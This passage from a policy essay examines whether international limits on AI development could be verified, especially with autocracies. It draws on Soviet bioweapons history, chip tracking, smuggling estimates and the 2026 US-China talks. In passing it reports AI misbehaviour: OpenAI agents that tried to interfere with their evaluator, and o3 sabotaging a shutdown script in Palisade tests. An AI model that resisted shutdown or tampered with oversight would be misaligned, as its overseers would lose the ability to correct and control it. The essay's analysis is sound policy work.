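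Vector may not be typical, since many scientists at the army's own institutes knew that they were making weapons. If 5,000 people knew, r would have had to be about 1 in 100,000 for the secret to have a roughly even chance of being kept. Fear would then have mattered much more. One program cannot show how much of the silence came from fear rather than ignorance.

Lack of opportunity also kept r low. Pasechnik defected on the first trip abroad that his superiors allowed him, so his earlier silence is weak evidence of loyalty. The formula assumes that people leak independently, but a change that affects everyone, such as the opening of borders or the fall of a government, can raise r for thousands of people at once.

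A leak exposes a violation only if people believe it, so the chance of exposure is lower than the chance that somebody talks. Soviet informants had told American intelligence about the Sverdlovsk epidemic by 1980, yet Western scientists still had reasonable doubts eight years later.

Other governments can try to raise r. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests creating anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects and having world leaders publicly declare that joining one is a serious offense, even under orders. A ruler could make the declaration and run a secret project anyway, but scientists would at least know that the work was forbidden. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them that theirs was.

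### What it means to find nothing

When inspectors find nothing, they may have missed a violation. For example, if 30 of 100 governments are cheating and inspectors catch 70 percent of them without accusing any innocent government, they expose 21 cheaters and miss 9. About 11 percent of the 79 governments with clean records are then cheating. If inspectors catch only 20 percent of the cheaters, they miss 24, and about 26 percent of the 94 governments with clean records are cheating.

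So a clean result from a strong check cuts the estimated probability of cheating from 30 percent to 11 percent, while one from a weak check hardly changes it. Insiders are part of the check, because their silence is some evidence of compliance in a country where reporters and employees can speak. It was almost no evidence in the Soviet Union of 1978, where they could not speak freely.

Repeating a weak check lowers suspicion less than running several independent ones. Three independent checks that each caught 20 percent of breaches would together lower the suspicion to about 18 percent if they found nothing. But inspectors who miss a laboratory once because it is underground or looks like a vaccine plant will probably miss it again.

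Strong checks also discourage governments from cheating. With G and L both at 10 and h at zero, a government has reason to cheat if it expects a 20 percent chance of detection, but not if it expects a 70 percent chance. The 30 percent starting figure is therefore probably too high under the strong check.

If the checks never produce false alarms, finding nothing can't make guilt more likely. American analysts came close to overlooking this with Iraq. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), Iraq's earlier deceptions had led the intelligence agencies to expect little direct evidence, so they relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons.

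Their reasoning was partly sound. If someone was 90 percent sure that Iraq was cheating, and a check that catches 70 percent of breaches found nothing, they should still have been about 73 percent sure. But they were wrong to give the inspectors' clean results almost no weight.

If the checks also wrongly accuse 5 percent of the 70 honest governments, that adds three or four to the accused. About 86 percent of the accused would then be guilty with the strong check, but only 63 percent with the weak one. Other governments would have good reason to hesitate before punishing anyone, which lowers L for real cheaters.

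### Why governments refuse strong inspections

In principle, governments could solve the problem of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement with perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be without one, and would spare both sides the cost of an arms race. If inspection had no other effects, they argue, governments could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

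Arms agreements are harder to reach because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base contains no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and the two states go on arming.

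Battleships between the world wars were hard to hide because they took years to build, usually in the open. Spies and newspapers could count them, so the naval treaties signed in Washington and London needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft required inspections because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections, partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen so low that its safety depended on nobody finding out. Inspections would also have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

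In Iraq, the security office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who learned how it concealed documents could also learn how it protected him. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had agents in some inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with plotters. Coe and Vaynman report that nearly all the obstructed inspections were at sites such as his palaces and the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

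Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty limited inspectors' access. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

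Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be worse for closed states. Inspectors learn little that is not already public in a country with a free press and privately owned sites, but every visit is a risk when the army owns the sites and the government hides corruption or dissent. This is a serious problem for an agreement with an autocracy, because outsiders need more inspection to make up for insiders who stay silent, while the ruler can safely allow less.

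The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for the theory. Governments accepted it without inspections, even though spies and satellites could hardly detect a germ laboratory. Coe and Vaynman would expect such a deal only where the temptation to cheat was low, which is roughly how Henry Kissinger described the situation to Richard Nixon. But they assume that each side knows how tempted the other is, and the Americans misjudged Soviet interest in the weapons.

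### The danger to the ruler

Germ weapons in a locked store mainly endanger other people, but a very capable AI might escape the control of the government that built it, and the ruler could then be among the first to lose power. This is the best reason to hope that even an unobserved ruler would keep an AI slowdown agreement. In the model, when h is at least as large as G, cheating brings the ruler no net gain, even if nobody ever discovers it.

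*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the choice in the same way: a government will leave an agreement if its better chance of winning the race outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, a secret advance raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent. If it did not raise that chance, the gain would be 1.2 instead of 0.7, and checks would have to catch 44 percent of breaches instead of 32.

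Fudenberg and Koh reach a stronger result. When the shared risk of disaster is high enough, going slowly can be stable, unlike all-out racing. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, either can happen. But the firms in their model know how dangerous the technology is, while real governments disagree about it.

A shared danger can also weaken the punishment for cheating. Gan considers a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to race in response would not be credible. L would shrink just when h was largest. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race easier to survive.

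Only the harm that the ruler expects affects the decision. Suppose that G and L are 10 and the true h is 12, so cheating is a mistake whatever the chance of detection. A ruler who believes that h is 1 will still cheat whenever p is below 0.45. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a useful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, they may see little gain in secretly racing toward it, but also little danger.

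The Soviet reaction to the Sverdlovsk leak is discouraging. The leadership kept the program going even after the leak killed dozens of Soviet citizens. The leaders suffered almost none of the harm, because the victims lived far from Moscow and their families could not vote anyone out or read the truth in a newspaper.

The accident did not threaten the Politburo, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. An accident with plague or smallpox could have. The Soviet program worked on both diseases, so its leaders evidently accepted the risk. In 1969 the CIA had relied partly on a similar argument, citing the vulnerability of the Soviet population, but the argument proved wrong within three years.

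AI could still turn out differently. Soviet leaders could treat the leak as the result of poor maintenance at one building, which better management would prevent. An AI that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown would be harder to dismiss, and a ruler who fears a coup has particular reason to worry about a system that could act against him or serve a rival. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from losing control of such systems. He cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

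But a ruler would first have to hear about the danger from the secret project's managers, who might lose their budgets or their freedom for reporting it.

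## What a government could hide in AI development

Whether a government could expect to hide a breach depends on what the breach requires and how much of that outsiders can see. A large garage might be enough for making germ weapons, but it could not hold the chips, power supply and cooling that developers now use to train a leading AI model. But it could easily hold enough chips for a good deal of AI research, so limits on training leading models would be much easier to check than limits on that research.

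### What a breach needs

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, which takes an enormous number of calculations on thousands of chips at once. Analysts often measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centers, the research group Epoch AI estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents, supplies its computers with 237 megawatts and cost $9 billion. The group based the computing and power estimates on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, regulatory filings and what it knows about the chips.

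| | Germ weapons | A large AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Fermenters and dryers that drug companies also use | Thousands of chips from a few manufacturers |
| Power | About as much as an ordinary factory | 10 megawatts or more, day and night |
| Buildings | Anything from a garage to a four-story plant | A data center with conspicuous cooling equipment |
| Staff | A few who know the purpose, and many who need not | Hundreds of specialists |
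| Time | Days to grow a batch, years to develop a weapon | Weeks or months of continuous computing |
| Product | Material that someone has to store | A file that someone can copy |

AI development differs most from a biological weapons program in the equipment it needs. Bacteria multiply, so a weapons program can start with one vial, but a government has to make or buy every AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

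An AI model is easier to hide than a germ arsenal. UN inspectors in Iraq could look for warheads, but a government that promised to delete a forbidden model could keep a copy on a few disks. Most verification proposals therefore focus on the computing used to produce or run a model.

Large data centers are easy to find because their chips give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software searched satellite images for data centers. The software found every site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all those that used less. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container that looks ordinary from outside.

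These results come from a single test on sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say a government could conceivably hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

### Forbidden work in a permitted building

Knowing where a data center is doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The same chips can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

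Biopreparat's factories made real medicines, which explained their fermenters. Paying customers would likewise explain a declared data center's chips and electricity bill. A government could use part of the site for forbidden training, and the site would look the same in satellite photographs.

The number and speed of a data center's chips limit how much computing it can do in a month. Inspectors can therefore ask the owner to account for all of that computing, and can repeat some of the calculations to check the declared results. Inspectors at vaccine plants lacked this advantage, because they could not repeat a past fermentation to find out which microbe was in the tank. But the advantage depends on access to the data center and its records, which a government may refuse.

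### How visible each kind of breach would be

A cap on training compute limits the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, and I assume a training run achieves 40 percent of that. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three possible caps at that rate.

| Cap (calculations) | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
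|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Breaking the highest cap within a year would take a huge site, which outsiders would have a good chance of finding. A government could break the lowest in a month with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss. The strictest cap therefore bans the widest range of dangerous training, but it is also the hardest to verify.

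**Limits on chips.** An agreement could instead restrict how many AI chips a country makes, imports or owns. Large-scale secret production would now be difficult for China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. A government could more easily leave some of its existing chips out of its declaration or buy more through smugglers.

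**Bans on certain research** would be the hardest limits to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of them. According to the paper, AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs because only the chips and data centers have much physical presence, and research needs few of them.

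A secret research project might become visible later. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If inspectors monitored all the largest sites, they could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. This would not catch a government that also had a large hidden site.

The same paper guesses that a legal ban would cut work on leading AI systems to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. That is plausible for private companies, but not for a government that breaks its own ban and orders scientists to continue, as the Soviet Union did.

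**Delays before the next model.** An agreement might require developers to wait some months before they train, release or use a more capable model. Everyone would notice an early release, and an early training run would be about as visible as a breach of a compute cap. But a developer with a finished model could secretly use it inside the company, for example to help design its successor. This might need few chips in a building that was already allowed to run AI.

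Inspectors would also have little time to catch a violation. If the required wait were three months, an annual inspection could easily come after the developer had gained whatever it wanted from cheating. Longer pauses would be harder to monitor because the supply of chips would keep growing. In Gan's model, monitoring becomes too expensive at about 19 months. Verified safety research by both countries would move that point to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would move it to about 32.

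### The proposed checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the owner of a data center did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the site did any other computing, and whether there are any undeclared sites. A government needs to defeat the checks on only one of these questions to hide a violation.

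They propose six largely independent "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The first six rows of the table list these layers. The last two rows list more basic methods that Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using immediately (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

| Check | What it could detect | Readiness | Main gap |
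|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Computing that differs from the owner's declaration | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Flaws in chips already in use |
| Taps on data passing between chips | False declarations and undeclared work | In development | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Computing that the records do not explain | In development | Measurement errors could hide smaller runs |
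| Whistleblower programs | Any breach that an insider knows about | Ready | Insiders may be few, loyal or afraid |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories about any breach | Ready | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |
| Counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Ready if inspectors have access | Chips that nobody declared at the start |
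| On-site inspection | Hidden rooms and undeclared equipment | Ready if inspectors have access | Sites that inspectors do not know about |

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Developers are learning to split one training run across several places, so several small sites could do the work of a large one. But the chips still come from very few factories. Inspectors could record how many each data center has and install cameras to check that none leave.

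Chips might eventually reveal their locations by replying to messages from servers. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. The chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, so this method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

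Some chips already have features that could help them produce a signed record of which program they ran, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current designs would withstand a determined government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If 4 million chips had an unfixable flaw, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments could inspect them and attach them to existing equipment. A network tap records samples of the data that chips exchange. Power meters are simpler but less precise, and even small errors matter at a large site. A declared data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents provides 300,000 chip-days of computing in 30 days. If the inspectors' measurements could be wrong by 10 percent, 30,000 chip-days could go unexplained, enough for a training run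 of 10^24 calculations every month. Inspectors could therefore use sensors like these to enforce a high cap much better than a low one.

Inspectors would also need to repeat some of the declared work without learning the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected country would control the room around them and everything that left it. The only output might be a "pass" or a "fail". If this worked, it would ease the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and address the worry about company secrets that helped defeat the bioweapons protocol in 2001.

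Scher and Thiergart also favor the cruder method of limiting connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data when they train a large model together, but they need to send out very little to answer users' questions. If each group of 128 chips had only a slow connection to the outside, a data center could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm that the connections were limited, but would not need to see any code.

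AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a developer's staff, with access to its hardware and research projects, could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The article compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing.

The comparison is fair for a site that inspectors already occupy. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. But Iraq enriched uranium in undeclared buildings at a complex that international inspectors regularly visited. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors the right to enter suspicious places at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections and its parties cannot refuse them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no country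 has ever requested one.

**Insiders.** A large AI project involves many people who could reveal it. In developers' own papers, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These figures probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as builders and maintenance workers. To encourage insiders to report violations, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those paid by the US securities regulator, which have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010.

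Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not quietly cut off contact. They would show employees the employer's declarations, because staff can't report a false statement they have never seen. This would help against compartmentation. A Biopreparat scientist who knew only one part of the program could have compared that part with what the government was telling foreigners, but would have been no less afraid of the KGB.

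Intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and satellites to watch a country without its permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several for future AI agreements. Agencies can also track purchases and the movements of specialists. But they often cannot publish what they know without exposing how they learned it, which makes it harder to persuade other countries to respond.

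Progress on the technical checks has been slow. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years more work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found hardware-based checks "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

Chinese and Western researchers reached a similar view on November 24, 2026, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They sort the options into checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say these vary in maturity, and that officials and companies from both countries would have to help find arrangements acceptable to each side. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that specialists from both countries can at least agree on what needs testing.

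The slow progress matters most for an agreement with an autocracy. Whistleblower programs and interviews are ready now, but a ruler who can frighten employees can weaken them more easily than other checks. The devices that would depend less on employees are unfinished. For the next few years, an agreement with China would therefore have to rely heavily on foreign intelligence and on chip counts and site inspections, both of which need the Chinese government's permission.

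### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its enforcement record is the best available evidence of how well anyone can track chips today.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. This would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in the country, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The true figure could plausibly be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

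Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. First, its researchers added up the chips reported in court cases and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for allegations that might be false, chips that might never have arrived and undetected smuggling, their middle estimate was 530,000. Second, they estimated the size of the black market inside China from the number of dealers and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

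The two results are reassuringly close, but the ranges are wide and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The first method depends most on Epoch AI's guess that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, which is based partly on the rough detection rate for tax evasion.

Later evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. A gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by any differences in how the two countries classify goods.

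The largest cases are still allegations. American prosecutors charged three men linked to a California company in March 2026 with conspiring to sell China billions of dollars' worth of servers containing Nvidia chips (The Washington Times, 2026). Epoch AI identifies the company as Supermicro and puts the total at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of this equipment reached China, though other passages suggest that they think at least half of the total did.

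The case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows both the value and the limits of counting. Epoch AI cites reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Comparing the two figures revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where the missing chips had gone. A similar comparison had helped to expose Iraq's biological program. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the United States confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

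Other governments have also begun to act against chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

A count of the chips inside China would also miss computing that Chinese companies control elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally let them rent chips in other countries. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Neither arrangement is smuggling, but an agreement limiting each country's computing would need to specify which country's total includes these chips.

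Under my assumptions, a single project with all 660,000 H100-equivalents could reach the highest of the three caps in about six weeks. The chips are spread among many buyers, including customers of small dealers who sell a few dozen at a time. But a government could probably collect a large number of them, and foreigners would have trouble working out which ones it had taken.

On the other hand, the smugglers have been evading a rather weak system. Nobody keeps a complete international register of chips, and most chips have no mechanism for verifying their location. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the Chinese police have no reason to look for them. An agreement could change all of this, at least for new chips.

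The older chips would remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million also have known owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think something like a million are unaccounted for. That is an uncomfortably high rough upper limit on the size of a secret stockpile when an agreement begins.

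### Cheaper training and fewer witnesses

A breach will become harder to detect as chips and training methods improve. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the Google site in Nebraska to have about four and a half times its present computing power by late 2028 while using only two-thirds more electricity.

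A forbidden training run that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents today would use about 120 megawatts at the Nebraska site's present efficiency. If better methods halved the necessary computing each year, the same run would need 25,000 H100-equivalents in two years. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the site, those would use about 11 megawatts, barely above the size at which the satellite test began to miss data centers. The halving rate is only an illustration, but the computing needed for a given training run and the power needed for that computing are both falling.

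An agreement could slow these trends by restricting new chips and research into more efficient training, which is why some proposals combine a compute cap with a research ban. The cap would then depend on the ban, which is much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defenses.

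As Baker and colleagues point out, AI could also leave fewer people able to expose a secret project if it takes over the work of engineers and researchers. By the arithmetic used earlier for leaks, if each insider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of talking in a given year, cutting their number from 500 to 50 would reduce the yearly chance of exposure from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The Soviet Union needed special shops, closed cities and the KGB to keep its scientists quiet, but a future ruler might need to watch only a few dozen people.

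*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that secret data centers are the most difficult problem for verification. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, so intelligence agencies can look for either. Once AI can do the research, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. The paper adds that automation would also help verification in one way, because inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research far more closely than the law would let them monitor people.

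Some people would still have to build and maintain the data center and decide what the AI should work on. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training from its own systems, but the people it asked to do so would learn that it was planning to cheat.

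## The dispute over AI agreements with autocracies

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the development of AI. In 2026 their presidents agreed to hold talks, to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has published a way to check these promises. American writers disagree about whether Washington should seek a limit on AI development, and several cite Soviet cheating.

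### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Before 2026 the American and Chinese governments had held official talks on AI only once, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Joe Biden, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese diplomats complained about controls on chip exports. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, never an AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

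Official talks then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks at three summits.

| Summit | What they announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the two governments on AI | Who would attend |
| Washington, September | A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
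| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | What the guardrails are and how anyone would check |

On the second day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By then, officials had held the first session of a new dialogue between the two governments, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel at the end of the summit. They also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

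The two announcements used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one still calls it AI. The name hardly matters, but the difference is a reason to check American descriptions of what China has accepted against the Chinese ones.

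The November promises do badly on that check. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he spoke against global AI rules at the Asia-Pacific summit the same day. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

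Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the military understanding on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions: that humans take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that no "major military operation" begins without a human. The second version would let AI launch a small strike alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Even a clear rule would be hard to check, because a strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the target or approved a hundred targets in a minute.

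A channel for reporting AI incidents is more practical. A paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other, and a quick call might prevent that. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests reporting incidents within about 72 hours, as aviation and nuclear power already do. But a government is unlikely to report an accident in a project it had promised not to run, just as Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on tainted meat to hide a banned bioweapons program.

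Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their commitments so far are too limited for either government to violate secretly.

### The case against signing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want to keep it that way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. American institutions enforce treaties, so American companies would mostly obey limits on AI.
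2. The Chinese Communist Party puts politics above law and intends to cheat, so Chinese companies would not obey them.
3. Inspectors could not catch the cheating. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change in the equipment.
4. An agreement would therefore slow only the United States, and China, which is behind, would catch up.
5. So the United States should sign nothing, deny China the inputs it needs and develop AI as fast as possible.

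The second premise depends on the type of government. Dodge and Hochberg accept that the party has strong domestic control and expect it to use this to protect cheating. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. But by their own account, the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to punish them. Those violations also began under Weimar's elected governments, so they are poor evidence about autocracies.

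Dodge and Hochberg's third premise is sound for limits on how people use AI and for bans on research. It is much weaker for limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can usually find. They also want Washington to control chips that China rents abroad and even those "already in the wild". Chips will get past the embargo unless American officials can track them well enough to do this, and that tracking would also let them check compliance with a good part of a limit on computing.

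Dodge and Hochberg could answer that an embargo slows China even if some goods get through, and needs nobody's consent, while a treaty that one side violates holds back the side that complies. This is a good answer if China is the main danger. But they also describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. An embargo on China would not stop an American system from resisting its operators. They write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, but this helps only if the better AI follows its operators' instructions.

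McGuire also opposes an agreement now, but thinks one may become possible. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then want limits on American AI, and would keep its side of a deal for fear that superior American models could detect a violation. On this view, whether China complies depends on the balance of power, not just on its type of government. McGuire says that China has a poor record on its arms control commitments, but gives no examples.

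Under McGuire's plan, an American government with a two-year lead would have less reason to accept limits on itself, and China would have to trust it not to use the lead. China might also close the gap without American chips. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators agreed that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. McGuire would reply that self-sufficiency takes years, and that the alternatives are helping China catch up or waiting for a disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. He points out that Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

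### Two warnings from history

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 article from a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes signing for different reasons. It argues that verification is weak and that countries lose little by breaking a promise, and does not mention autocracy as a cause. It cites the bioweapons ban as an example of secret violation and the Washington Naval Treaty as an example of open withdrawal.

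The naval treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could have three tons for every five that Britain or the United States had. R Street argues that the other navies spent a decade planning around these limits, and that Japan's withdrawal in 1934 left them unprepared for a rival that built without restriction.

The treaty explains only part of that weakness. Japan gave the required two years' notice, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936 and everyone knew in advance that they would end. The United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. Congress did not authorize a fleet of full treaty size until 1934, so American unwillingness to pay for ships must also have contributed.

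Openly withdrawing from an agreement could do more harm in AI, because two years is a very long time in that field. If an AI agreement required three months' notice, as the bioweapons ban does, a government could prepare its data centers during a pause, give notice, and begin training on the first legal day. A longer notice period and a rule against stockpiling chips would help, but they wouldn't address secret work.

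R Street recommends talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels without enforceable limits, which is close to what the two governments agreed to in September. This approach avoids the danger that only one country obeys a limit, but it leaves both free to race, so it satisfies only people who think the race is safe enough.

### Beijing's own reasons for limits

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its memo is mostly quotations, but they support an argument of this kind:

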